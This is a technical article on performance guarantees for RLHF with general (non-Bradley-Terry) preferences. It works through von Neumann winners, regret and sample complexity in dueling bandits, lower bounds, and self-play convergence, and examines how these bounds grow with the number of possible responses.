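# How performance guarantees for RLHF with general preferences depend on the size of the action space

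## General preferences, regret and what makes a bound vacuous

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers of large language models use it late in training, and researchers also apply it to robots and other control problems. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure for language models. The developer samples pairs of responses to a set of prompts, and labellers pick the better response in each pair. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a single score. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

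A performance guarantee for RLHF is a theorem that bounds how far the trained model can fall short of the best one, given a learning procedure, a number of comparisons and some assumptions about people's preferences. Many of these bounds grow with K, the number of available actions. For a language model, K is the number of possible responses to a prompt, which is so large that whether a bound is useful in practice depends on how fast it grows with K.

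### Preferences with and without a hidden score

In this literature a language model is a policy: a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response for every prompt. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which every response a to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, a) and only the difference between two scores matters:

P(a beats b given x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))))

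Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a lead of one point gives a win rate of about 73%.

A general preference function does not require a score for each response. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) starts directly from the probability P(a beats b given x) for every prompt x and every pair of responses a and b, and requires only that P(a beats b) + P(b beats a) = 1. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case, as *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out. The general case leaves much more to learn. For one prompt with K responses, a Bradley-Terry model has K − 1 free parameters, since only differences between scores matter, while a general preference function has K(K − 1)/2. With 1,000 responses, that is 999 parameters compared with 499,500.

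Labellers' combined preferences can form a cycle even when each labeller is consistent. Suppose a prompt has three responses, and 25% of labellers rank them A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 40% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B with probability 0.65 (first and third groups), B beats C with probability 0.60 (first and second), and C beats A with probability 0.75 (second and third). *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the version with three equal groups, which social choice theorists call the Condorcet paradox.

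No reward function fits these preferences, because it would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A) all at once. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) finds the same contradiction in a different cycle. Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along a chain, so win rates of 0.65 for A over B and 0.60 for B over C would make A beat C about 74% of the time, but only 25% of labellers prefer A to C. If a developer fits the model anyway, and labellers compare each pair equally often, the fitted scores rank the responses by total wins and C scores highest. A policy that simply maximises the reward then always answers C, although 60% of labellers prefer B to C.

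It is less clear how often such cycles arise among real responses. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, some reward function reproduces all the majority choices exactly when the responses contain no cycle. They also prove that the chance of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, provided that at least three labellers draw their rankings at random from a distribution that favours no response too strongly. That condition poorly describes people who agree that most strings of words are nonsense, but a cycle among a few sensible answers is enough to rule out a reward function that reproduces all the majority choices. In their simulation with only three responses, about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings produce cycles. Ye and colleagues report that fitted Bradley-Terry models predict human choices with only about 70% accuracy, and they take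 this as a sign that the model is too simple. This evidence is weak because noisy labels would produce a similar figure.

### The von Neumann winner and the gap

If every response loses to some other response, "best" has to be defined differently. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues proposed the von Neumann winner, a policy, usually randomised, that wins at least half the time against every other policy. Swamy and colleagues prefer the older name, minimax winner. It is the symmetric Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit a policy and receive the probability that a labeller prefers their policy's response.

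With finitely many responses a winner always exists. The game is symmetric, so neither seat has an advantage and the value of the game must be one half. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then supplies a policy that secures this value whatever the opponent does. (Infinite spaces need further conditions.)

To find the winner for the cycle above, suppose the policy answers A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, and draws against each fixed answer. Against an opponent who always answers A, the policy's probability of winning is one half when it also answers A, 0.15 lower when it answers B, and 0.25 higher when it answers C, so −0.15b + 0.25c = 0. Similarly, drawing against B requires 0.15a − 0.10c = 0. Since the three probabilities add up to one, a = 0.20, b = 0.50 and c = 0.30. This mixture also draws against C.

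In a three-response cycle, each response gets a weight proportional to the winning margin between the other two. B gets the largest weight, even though C wins more comparisons in total, because B beats C and C's margin over A is the widest. This rule agrees with the equilibrium that Munos and colleagues calculate for another cycle with slightly unequal groups. They point out that a small change in group sizes moves the equilibrium only slightly, but can make the reward-maximising policy jump from always giving one response to always giving another.

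The winner can be a single response rather than a mixture. Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, this happens exactly when one response beats every other response head to head. The other responses may still form a cycle among themselves.

The gap measures how far a policy π falls short of the winner:

gap(π) = 1/2 − (the lowest value of P(π beats π′) over all opponents π′)

It is zero for the von Neumann winner and positive for any policy that some opponent beats more than half the time. For a single prompt, the worst opponent can always be one fixed response, because a policy's win rate against a mixture of responses is an average of its win rates against each one, and so can't be lower than the lowest of them. With many prompts, the win rate is averaged over prompts, and the opponent can give a different response to each. The policies below are all for the three-response cycle.

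| Policy | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Always C | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Each response a third of the time | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| A 20%, B 50%, C 30% (the winner) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A policy that always answers A has a gap of 0.25, because it wins only 25% of the time against an opponent that always answers C. Choosing among the three responses at random, without any knowledge of the preferences, gives a smaller gap than always giving the same one.

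Papers measure this gap differently. Dudík and colleagues score each comparison as +1 or −1, which doubles every gap. Ye and colleagues also consider a duality gap, the sum of both players' shortfalls, which is twice the gap when both players use the same policy.

### Regret, sample complexity and the step between them

Suppose that learning proceeds in T rounds. In round t the learner holds a policy π_t, obtains one comparison and revises the policy. Regret is the sum of the gaps of all the policies it used:

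regret(T) = gap(π_1) + gap(π_2) + … + gap(π_T)

Wu and colleagues use this definition, with a penalty term in the gap. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, compare it with a weaker one in which the opponent must stay the same in all rounds. For example, over 100 rounds a learner might always answer A in 20, always B in 50 and always C in 30. No fixed opponent gains anything over the whole run, so the weaker regret is zero. If the opponent can adapt to each round's policy, the stronger regret is 20 × 0.25 + 50 × 0.15 + 30 × 0.10 = 15.5. A theorem about the weaker regret therefore guarantees nothing about the policy in any particular round.

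Either kind does give assurance about the average policy, the one that picks a round at random and then answers as the learner would have answered in that round. Its win rate against any opponent is the average of the win rates of π_1 to π_T against that opponent. Its shortfall against the opponent is therefore the average of their shortfalls, none of which exceeds the gap of the policy concerned. Hence

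gap(average policy) ≤ regret(T) / T

In the run of 100 rounds, the average policy is the von Neumann winner, so its gap is zero. The strong regret gives a bound of 0.155, which is correct but loose. Lee and colleagues also prove the inequality for games with a penalty term, because the penalty on an average policy is never larger than the average of the individual policies' penalties.

Sample complexity is the number of comparisons a procedure needs to reach a gap of at most ε. Theorems usually guarantee this only with probability at least 1 − δ, since an unlucky run of labels can mislead any learner. The inequality above converts a regret bound into a sample complexity. If the regret is at most c√(KT) for some constant c, the average policy has a gap of at most c√(K/T), which falls to ε when T reaches c²K/ε². Halving the target gap therefore takes four times as many comparisons. If regret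 grows only logarithmically in T, the number of comparisons needed grows roughly as 1/ε, and halving the target gap takes little more than twice as many.

A sample complexity bound can also be converted into a regret bound, but the result is weaker. Dudík and colleagues describe a learner that explores first and then exploits. It uses n rounds for comparisons, each adding at most 1/2 to the regret, and plays the policy it has learned for the remaining T − n. If n = c²K/ε² comparisons guarantee a gap of ε, the total regret is at most n/2 + Tε. The best choice of ε makes this 1.5(c²K)^(1/3) T^(2/3), which grows faster in T than the earlier √T bound. A bound on sample complexity is therefore somewhat less informative than a bound on regret, at least for someone who cares about performance during learning. A developer who intends to release only the final model may not care about that performance.

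### The game with a penalty

Much of the theory concerns a modified game. Write π₀ for the reference policy, the model before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of π's probability for the response divided by π₀'s. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. In the KL-regularised game, the first player's value is

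P(π beats π′) − β KL(π ‖ π₀) + β KL(π′ ‖ π₀)

so that each player pays for departing from the reference policy. The multiplier β is the KL weight; many papers write 1/η for it. Practitioners use the penalty because, as Ye and colleagues explain, a learned preference model tends to be accurate only near the responses on which it was trained.

In the regularised game the gap is again one half minus the value against the worst opponent, with the KL terms included. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, state the condition that picks out its unique equilibrium, here for a single prompt:

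π(a) is proportional to π₀(a) × exp(P(a beats π) / β)

The equilibrium policy raises the probability of responses that do well against the policy itself, and a small β makes this adjustment strong. In the three-response cycle, with a reference policy that gives each response one third, the solution at β = 1 is about 32% A, 33% B and 35% C, which is close to the reference. At β = 0.1 it is about 22%, 37% and 41%. As β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the unregularised winner's 20%, 50% and 30%.

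All these policies have a gap of zero in their own regularised games. Without the penalty, however, the first has a gap of about 0.047 and the second about 0.017. A small regularised gap is thus a statement about a compromise between winning comparisons and staying near π₀, and only for small β does it come close to a statement about winning comparisons. (The penalty also changes what researchers can prove about the speed of learning.)

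### Vacuous bounds and the number of responses

A bound is vacuous if it is no smaller than the bound that holds for every policy. A win rate cannot fall below zero, so the unregularised gap is at most one half for every policy, even one that outputs random characters. Regret over T rounds is therefore at most T/2. A theorem that bounds regret by T/2 or more may be correct, but it gives no reason to choose its algorithm over any other.

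For a regret bound of c√(KT) the test is simple. The bound is below T/2 only if 2c√K < √T, that is, once

T > 4c²K

With c = 1, the bound becomes informative after 12 comparisons for three responses and after 4,000 for a thousand. Passing this threshold only guarantees that the average policy is better than the worst conceivable one. To guarantee a gap of 0.05, the learner needs 400c²K comparisons, a hundred times as many as the threshold requires.

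In the regularised game, a policy far from the reference can have a gap above one half, so a bound should be compared with the gap of the reference policy. The reference policy incurs no penalty, and any penalty on its opponent counts in its favour. Its value therefore never drops below zero, and its gap is at most one half. A useful bound must still be below one half, because a developer can guarantee a gap of at most one half without any preference training.

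If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and its answers are 100 tokens long, there are K = (10^5)^100 = 10^500 possible responses. A regret bound of √(KT) is then vacuous unless the number of comparisons, T, exceeds 4 × 10^500. For a billion comparisons, the bound is about 3 × 10^254, but the regret cannot exceed 500 million.

Nearly all of these strings are gibberish that no trained model would produce, but a worst-case bound cannot take this into account. Such a bound holds for every preference function the assumptions allow, and general preference functions include some in which one particular string of gibberish beats everything else. Excluding those functions requires an additional assumption. Crudely excluding gibberish strings would not help much either, because if only one string in 10^400 were a sensible answer, 10^100 would remain.

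How a bound depends on K matters more than whether it does. If K is 10^500, its natural logarithm is about 1,151, so a bound of √(T log K) would pass the test after roughly 4,600 comparisons, which a small team of labellers could supply. A bound that doesn't depend on K can still be vacuous if another constant in it is enormous.

Continuous controls, such as the torque of a robot's motor, are worse still because K is infinite, so a bound that grows with K is infinite too. A better proof cannot always fix this. *On Local Regret* (2012) observes that in some infinite action spaces no learner can bring its average regret to zero, because high payoffs always lie just beyond the largest action it has tried.

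### Duels, datasets and known games

Theorems about general preferences answer three different questions, and K has a different role in each.

In the online setting, the learner chooses which responses to compare, and each comparison is called a duel. The learner has to try responses to find out how they fare, so regret, the total loss from trying worse responses, is the natural measure of how fast it improves. If preferences between untried responses can be anything at all, the learner cannot infer them from past duels, and its regret depends on K, the number of responses to try.

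In the offline setting, a learner must use a fixed dataset that somebody else collected. It doesn't explore, so there is no regret during learning, and performance is measured by the final policy's gap as a function of the number of comparisons. Ye and colleagues treat this setting separately from the online one, which makes sense because the learner can't collect comparisons that the dataset lacks. A million comparisons between short, polite answers may reveal nothing about long ones. Performance therefore depends on which responses the dataset contains, and K matters mostly because important responses are easier to leave out when the response space is large.

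The remaining question is how many steps an algorithm needs to find the winner when the preference function is known, or when a computer can evaluate it for any pair of responses. Swamy and colleagues study a case of this kind, in which a policy improves by playing against itself. The algorithm has nothing to learn about people, so the relevant measure is computation rather than labels, and K affects the number of steps or the size of the tables that the algorithm has to store.

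Practical systems often combine these questions. Munos and colleagues first fit a preference model to human comparisons and then look for the equilibrium of the fitted model. If the fitted probability is within ε of the true one for every pair of responses, the win rate between any two policies is also within ε of its true value, so the fitted model's equilibrium has a true gap of at most ε. But the fitted model must be this accurate on every pair, and with 10^500 possible responses there are about 5 × 10^999 pairs.

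## Worst-case proofs for a finite list of actions

A learner that chooses its own duels can find the von Neumann winner without accurately estimating the win rate for every pair of responses. Estimating one win rate to within ε takes about 1/ε² duels, so testing every pair among a thousand responses with ε = 0.05 would take about 200 million. With K responses, the best algorithms need about K/ε² duels in total, which is 400,000 in this example, up to a constant factor. No algorithm can improve on that rate in the worst case.

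### Two learners that duel each other

These algorithms come from work on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of K actions and sees only that action's reward. Sparring runs two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other. In every round, each copy picks a response and a labeller compares the two. The copy whose response wins receives a reward of 1, and the other receives 0. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims proposed the method in 2014 without a regret guarantee (Hilgendorf, 2018, *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*). Dudík and colleagues proved one the following year.

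Each copy faces an ordinary bandit problem, except that its rewards change as the other copy learns. It therefore needs an algorithm that can handle arbitrary changes in the rewards, such as Exp3. Exp3 keeps a running total for each response. After each round, it divides the reward by the probability of the response it picked, and adds the result to that response's total. The division makes up for the rounds in which it picked other responses, so every total is correct on average. In the next round, it picks each response with probability proportional to exp(λ × total), where λ is a learning rate.

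Over T rounds, the expected reward of Exp3 falls short of that of the best single response by at most

(ln K)/λ + λKT/2

The first term arises because the algorithm starts with no information about which of the K responses is best. The second comes from noise in the reward estimates. If Exp3 picks a response with probability p, its estimate for that response has a variance of up to about 1/p, and weighting these variances by p and summing over the K responses gives at most about K. The best choice of λ makes the whole bound √(2KT ln K). If the copy received the rewards of all K responses in every round, the K in the second term would disappear. This is roughly why regret depends on K only through its logarithm when preferences are known, the case that *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) covers.

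Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, give a short proof that carries such bounds over to duels. Take any fixed response k, and suppose that the two copies pick a and b. One of them wins, so together they earn exactly 1. If each copy had played k against the other's actual choice, their combined expected reward would have been P(k beats a) + P(k beats b). Their combined shortfall is therefore

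P(k beats a) + P(k beats b) − 1

Half of this is the regret of the duel, which is the average amount by which k's win rate against the two chosen responses exceeds one half. So the regret of sparring is the average of two ordinary bandit regrets. Saha and Gaillard use a more refined bandit algorithm than Exp3 to remove the logarithm and obtain a bound of order √(KT), even if the preferences change from round to round.

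Although the preference matrix has K(K − 1)/2 unknown entries, the regret bound does not grow as K² because each copy tracks only K totals, which record how well each response does against whatever the other copy currently plays. Neither copy estimates individual entries. Saha and Gaillard also analyse a simpler algorithm that compares the remaining responses in turn and drops the clear losers. Its regret is at most 2K√(T log(KT/δ)), about √K times larger, and the proof requires a Condorcet winner, a single response that beats every other.

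This is the weaker regret, with the same opponent in all rounds, so it bounds only the average policy's gap, which is of order √(K/T). *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) shows that when there is a Condorcet winner, the current policy also approaches the equilibrium, at a rate of about 1/√T, but with a constant that depends on the preferences.

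### Many prompts and many policies

With more than one prompt, the learner has to choose among policies. Dudík and colleagues fix a finite class Π of policies and ask for a randomised policy that no member of the class beats. They run two copies of Exp4.P, a bandit algorithm that keeps a weight for every policy. With probability at least 1 − δ the regret is of order

√(KT ln(|Π|/δ))

where |Π| is the number of policies. The result holds even if an adversary picks the prompts and the preferences.

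The number of policies matters much less than the number of responses per prompt, K, because it enters the bound only through its logarithm. With 1,000 prompts and ten responses to each, there are 10^1000 ways to assign one response to every prompt, but the logarithm of that number is only about 2,300. Each duel gives information about every policy that would have chosen either of the two responses to that prompt, so a very large class of policies can share the same data. K stays outside the logarithm because, without further assumptions, a duel between two responses gives no information about a third.

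A developer with a short list of finished models can avoid the problem by treating each model as an action. With 20 models, K is 20 no matter how many responses each model could produce, and a bound of √(KT) guarantees a gap of 0.05 after 8,000 duels. The guarantee then holds only against the other 19 models on the list.

Exp4.P needs time and memory proportional to |Π|, so it cannot handle 10^1000 policies. Dudík and colleagues therefore also give two algorithms that assume a classification oracle, a routine that takes the loss of every action on a list of prompts and returns the policy in the class with the lowest total loss. Both algorithms first collect duels between responses drawn uniformly at random. For each duel, they build a matrix with the outcome multiplied by K² in that pair's entry and zero in all the others. This matrix is correct on average but very noisy, so these algorithms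 need more duels than Exp4.P. They then solve the estimated game by calling the oracle repeatedly. In the table, L stands for ln(|Π|/δ), and constant factors are omitted.

| Algorithm | Duels for a gap of ε | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Sparring with Exp4.P | KL/ε² | One weight per policy, updated every round |
| SparringFPL | K²L/ε² | K⁶L/ε⁴ oracle calls |
| ProjectedGD | K²L/ε² | K⁸/ε⁴ oracle calls |

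The oracle algorithms replace |Π| with its logarithm in the computation, but they need another factor of K in the data. If the learner explores first and then plays the policy it has found, its regret is of order K^(2/3) T^(2/3) L^(1/3). If constants are left out, that bound is vacuous until T exceeds 8K²L, compared with 4KL for sparring. The computation is also heavy for all but the smallest lists. With ten responses and ε = 0.1, ProjectedGD needs on the order of 10^12 oracle calls. Dudík and colleagues defend the uniform exploration on the grounds that many large companies lack the infrastructure to change what they test after every result.

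### One hidden response

Suppose that one response h beats every other with probability 1/2 + ε, that all other pairs tie, and that the learner does not know which response is h. Consider a policy that gives h with probability q. Against an opponent that always answers h, it wins half the time when it also answers h, and with probability 1/2 − ε otherwise. Its win rate is therefore 1/2 − ε(1 − q). No other opponent does better against it, so

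gap = ε(1 − q)

The learner has to find h to make the gap small. Any duel without h is a fair coin toss and gives no information about where h is, while a duel with h is a slightly biased toss. The KL divergence between the two kinds of toss is about 2ε², and at most 3ε² when ε ≤ 1/4.

Now compare this situation with one in which all K responses tie. Every duel has two places, so in T duels the average response appears at most 2T/K times. Divergences add up over duels, so, averaged over the K candidates for h, the total divergence between the two situations is at most 6ε²T/K. Pinsker's inequality says that no probability can differ between them by more than the square root of half the divergence. If all responses tie, nothing points to h, and the learner gives it a probability of 1/K on average. Hence

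average q ≤ 1/K + ε√(3T/K)

After T = K/(48ε²) duels, the last term is 1/4. With at least four responses, the average q is then at most 1/2, so for some choice of h the expected gap is at least ε/2. An algorithm that guarantees a smaller expected gap for every preference function therefore needs more than K/(48ε²) duels. For a thousand responses and a gap of 0.05, that is about 2,100 duels, far below the 400,000 from the upper bound. The constants are crude, but both bounds grow in proportion to K and to the inverse square of the gap.

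By the same argument, setting ε = √(K/(48T)) makes the expected regret at least √(KT)/14 when T is at least K/3. The best opponent is h in every round, so allowing the opponent to adapt does not change this bound. Sparring's regret is therefore the best possible up to a constant factor.

When T is much smaller than K, the learner's difficulty is no longer noise. Suppose that h wins every duel with certainty and that, to help the learner, the labeller points it out as soon as it appears. Each duel shows two responses. If h is equally likely to be any of the K, the learner has seen it after T duels with probability at most 2T/K, and one last guess adds 1/K. The policy in round t rests on t − 1 duels, so on average it gives h with probability at most (2t − 1)/K. Over T rounds these probabilities add up to T²/K, which gives

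expected regret ≥ (T/2)(1 − T/K)

The most regret any policy can incur is T/2. If T is a tenth of K, the regret is at least 90% of that maximum. Regret is linear in T while T stays well below K.

For a language model with 10^500 possible responses, a billion duels include h with probability at most 2 × 10^−491, so no better proof could turn √(KT) into a useful guarantee for such a model. With continuous controls and a single hidden setting, the probability of ever trying that setting can be exactly zero. Real preferences are not like this. People who like an answer usually also like the same answer with a comma moved, so a learner could use the win rates of similar responses to find h. But a proof can use that fact only if it assumes that similar responses have similar win rates.

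A clear favourite doesn't remove the dependence on K either. In *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015) assume a Condorcet winner and show that, as T grows, a consistently good algorithm has to compare a response i with a response j that beats it about (ln T)/d times to rule i out. Here d is the KL divergence between i's win rate against j and one half. If every inferior response wins 45% of its duels against the favourite and the inferior responses tie with one another, d is about 0.005. Over a billion rounds, each inferior response then needs about 4,100 comparisons, or roughly four million in total for a thousand responses. Saha and Gaillard achieve regret of matching order, the sum of (log T)/Δ over the inferior responses, where Δ is the favourite's margin over each one. This regret grows slowly with T but in proportion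 to K.

### Borda winners

The rate also depends on the target. The Borda score of a response is its probability of beating another response picked uniformly at random, and the Borda winner is the response with the highest score. In the three-response cycle, the scores are 0.45 for A, 0.475 for B and 0.575 for C, so C is the Borda winner. The Bradley-Terry model fitted to this cycle also put C first, so the Borda winner is close to the target of ordinary reward modelling.

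Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, define the regret of a round as the highest Borda score minus the average score of the two responses in the duel. If preferences change between rounds, the benchmark is the response with the highest total score. They prove that their algorithm's expected regret is at most 6(K log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3), and that every algorithm has regret of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3) on some preferences. When T exceeds K, this rate is larger than sparring's √(KT), even though it grows more slowly with K. With a thousand responses and a billion rounds, √(KT) is a million and K^(1/3) T^(2/3) is ten million. Because of the constant 6, the upper bound for a thousand responses is vacuous until about 1.5 million duels.

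The lower bound comes from preferences in which half of the responses are good and half are bad. Good responses tie with each other, bad ones tie with each other, and a good response beats a bad one 90% of the time. The exception is one good response that beats the bad ones with probability 0.9 + ε, which makes it the Borda winner. Because it ties with the other good responses, the learner can identify it only by pairing good responses with bad ones. Each such duel adds about 0.2 to the regret because one of the two responses is bad, and finding the winner takes about K/ε² of them. Settling for another good response instead adds regret on the order of ε per round, or εT over T rounds. The two totals balance when ε is about (K/T)^(1/3), and both are then on the order of K^(1/3) T^(2/3).

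These preferences are easy when the target is the von Neumann winner, because any good response ties with the other good ones and beats the bad ones. Its gap is therefore zero, and the learner doesn't need to find the special one. In the hidden-response example, the learner does need to find h, but every response it tries along the way has a gap of at most ε.

The difference matters less to someone who cares only about the final policy. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) proves that without structural assumptions, the number of comparisons needed to identify the Borda winner is proportional to the sum of 1/Δ² over the other responses, where Δ here is how far a response's score lies below the best. If all of them trail by the same Δ, this is about K/Δ², the same dependence on K as for the von Neumann winner. Hilgendorf counts only the better response in each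 duel, so a bad response adds no regret when it is paired with a good one, and proves a Borda regret of order √(KT log K). The T^(2/3) rate therefore comes mostly from counting the bad responses shown to people during learning. Those responses matter for a search engine, but may not matter to a developer who pays labellers to read them.

Some targets require more samples. In their survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) describe algorithms that look for the top few responses under several ranking rules. The sample complexity of these algorithms grows with K². They attribute this to the absence of any structure in the preferences, which means that in the worst case the learner must estimate the whole preference matrix.

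### Winners that mix only a few responses

A von Neumann winner may use only a few of the K responses. Balsubramani, Karnin and colleagues (2016), in *Instance-dependent Regret Bounds for Dueling Bandits*, prove that if the winner is unique and mixes s responses, their algorithm's regret is at most of order √(sT) plus a constant that depends on the preferences but not on T. As Busa-Fekete and colleagues explain, the algorithm keeps confidence bounds on the win rates and discards every response that these bounds rule out of the winner's mixture. The two copies then spar using only the remaining responses.

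Small mixtures occur in practice. Komiyama and colleagues reproduce a comparison of six search functions for a database of scientific papers. One function beats each of the other five, with win rates between 54% and 61%, so s is 1. If the winner among a thousand responses were a mixture of five, √(sT) would be about 14 times smaller than √(KT).

But the additive constant can be huge. In the hidden-response example, the winner is the single response h, so s = 1 and the first term is only √T. The lower bound still gives an expected regret of at least K/(96ε) after K/(48ε²) duels. At that point √T is only about √K/(7ε), so for large K the constant must account for nearly all of the regret and grow roughly like K/ε. The dependence on K has moved from the term that grows with T to the constant. This helps a search company with a few dozen ranking functions and millions of users a day, but not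 a learner with 10^500 responses, which would never finish discarding the bad ones.

### What generality costs

In the worst case, general preferences don't need far more duels than Bradley-Terry preferences, even though a general preference function has many more free parameters. The hidden-response preferences contain no cycle, and a Bradley-Terry model reproduces them exactly by giving h a score of ln((1/2 + ε)/(1/2 − ε)), or about 0.2 for ε = 0.05, and every other response a score of zero. The lower bound of order √(KT) therefore also applies to a learner that knows from the start that the preferences come from a reward. Such a learner could save a constant or logarithmic factor at most, since sparring achieves √(KT) without that knowledge.

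Two other results support this. Saha and colleagues cite a regret bound of order √(KT), tight up to logarithms, for duels in which every response has a hidden utility that an adversary may change from round to round. The rate is no better than this even though the learner sees the difference in utilities as well as the winner, which is more than a labeller's choice reveals. Komiyama and colleagues prove that their lower bound is the same whether the responses have a complete order or only a Condorcet winner, with possible cycles among the other responses. Their algorithm has regret of order K log T in both cases and doesn't require knowing which one applies.

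Cycles among the top responses may affect how regret grows with T. The bounds that are logarithmic in T require a Condorcet winner. Balsubramani and colleagues prove only a √(sT) bound when the winner is a mixture of several responses. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) investigates whether slower growth is possible in general zero-sum games. If the learner sees its reward but not the opponent's action, regret of order √T is unavoidable even in some games with two actions per player. The paper therefore lets the learner see both actions, as in a duel, and seeks regret that grows only like a power of log T, with a constant that depends on the payoff matrix and its dimensions.

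All these comparisons assume that the learner can choose any duel. Sparring avoids the K² dependence because each copy keeps testing responses against its current opponent. A learner with a fixed dataset cannot do this, and in that setting allowing general preferences does weaken the guarantee.

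## Convergence proofs for a known preference function

When the preference function is known, the number of rounds an algorithm needs to find the von Neumann winner can grow as slowly as ln K. Many published guarantees for language models make this assumption. They seem to depend little on the size of the response space because they assume P(a beats b) can be evaluated exactly for every pair of responses, and they count only the rounds of computation after that. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, call this planning, as opposed to learning from labels.

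In the hidden-response example, a learner facing 10^500 responses will almost certainly never try h, the one response that beats all the others. A computer given the preference function can calculate every response's win rate and identify h in the first round.

### Multiplicative weights in self-play

The standard algorithm for this computation is multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge. It starts with a policy π_1 that gives each response a probability of 1/K. In round t it calculates how often each response beats the current policy,

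g_t(a) = P(a beats π_t)

and multiplies the response's probability by exp(λ g_t(a)), where λ is a learning rate. It then divides the K results by their sum, Z_t, so that they add up to one again. Exp3 makes the same kind of update, but has to estimate the payoffs from one duel at a time.

A single copy of the algorithm is enough because, as Swamy and colleagues prove, two copies with the same starting policy would make identical updates. The game is symmetric, so both copies would face identical payoffs.

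In the three-response cycle, A, B and C win 46.7%, 48.3% and 55% of the time against the uniform policy. With λ = 1, the first update moves their probabilities from one third each to 32.2%, 32.8% and 35.0%. C's larger share then raises the win rate of B, which beats C, and lowers the win rate of A, which loses to C.

To bound the gap, take any response a. After T rounds its probability is

(1/K) × exp(λ × (g_1(a) + … + g_T(a))) / (Z_1 × … × Z_T)

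This cannot exceed one, so taking logarithms gives

λ × (g_1(a) + … + g_T(a)) ≤ ln K + ln Z_1 + … + ln Z_T

Z_t is the average of exp(λ g_t) over responses drawn from π_t. The average of g_t itself is the policy's win rate against itself, which is one half. Since g_t lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma gives ln Z_t ≤ λ/2 + λ²/8. Substituting this and dividing by λT leaves

(g_1(a) + … + g_T(a))/T − 1/2 ≤ (ln K)/(λT) + λ/8

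The left-hand side is the amount by which a's win rate against the average policy exceeds one half. The inequality holds for every a, so the right-hand side bounds the average policy's gap. The best learning rate is λ = √(8 ln K / T), which gives

gap(average policy) ≤ √(ln K / (2T))

For a thousand responses, this bound drops below one half after 14 rounds and reaches 0.05 after about 1,400. For 10^500 responses, ln K is about 1,151, and the bound drops below one half after about 2,300 rounds and reaches 0.05 after about 230,000.

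The ln K appears because every response starts with probability 1/K. If the algorithm starts from a trained language model π₀ instead, the term for an opponent that always gives response a becomes ln(1/π₀(a)). For a response with a starting probability of 10^−50, this is about 115, a tenth of ln K. For an opponent that uses a policy π′, the term is the divergence KL(π′ ‖ π₀).

These round counts don't include the computation within each round. Each round requires K win rates, each an average over K opposing responses, so it uses K² table entries. A laptop can quickly process the million entries for a thousand responses, but no computer could complete the first round with 10^500 responses or store the resulting policy.

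The guarantee also covers only the average policy. In the three-response cycle, the current policy circles the winner π* and moves further from it in every round, even as the average approaches it. One update changes KL(π* ‖ π_t) by ln Z_t − λP(π* beats π_t). In this cycle, π* has a win rate of 1/2 against every response, so the second term is λ/2. By Jensen's inequality, ln Z_t is larger than λ/2 unless all the win rates are equal, so the divergence grows. To use the average policy, a developer would have to keep the model from every round, which could mean storing 230,000 language models.

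### Where published bounds put the size of the response space

SPO, the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues, has a guarantee for the average policy. Nash-MD, by Munos and colleagues, adds the KL penalty and has a guarantee for the last policy, so a developer can discard the earlier ones. INPO, by Zhang and colleagues, has guarantees for both the average and the last policy. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) proves a faster convergence rate for the last policy. In the table, KL is the divergence from the regularised equilibrium to the last policy, and λ is the learning rate throughout.

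| Method | Guarantee after T rounds | Policy | Where the size of the response space enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | gap ≤ 2H√(ln M / T), for H steps with M actions each | Average | H and ln M |
| Nash-MD | KL ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1)) | Last | The choice of β |
| INPO | regularised gap of order max(Bβ, 1)√(D/T) | Average | B, a bound on log-probability ratios, and D, a divergence from the starting policy |
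| INPO | KL ≤ 32 max(Bβ, 1)²/(β²(T + 1)) | Last | B and the choice of β |
| EGPO | KL ≤ (1 − λβ)^T × starting KL | Last | The limit λ ≤ 1/(β + 2K + 1) |

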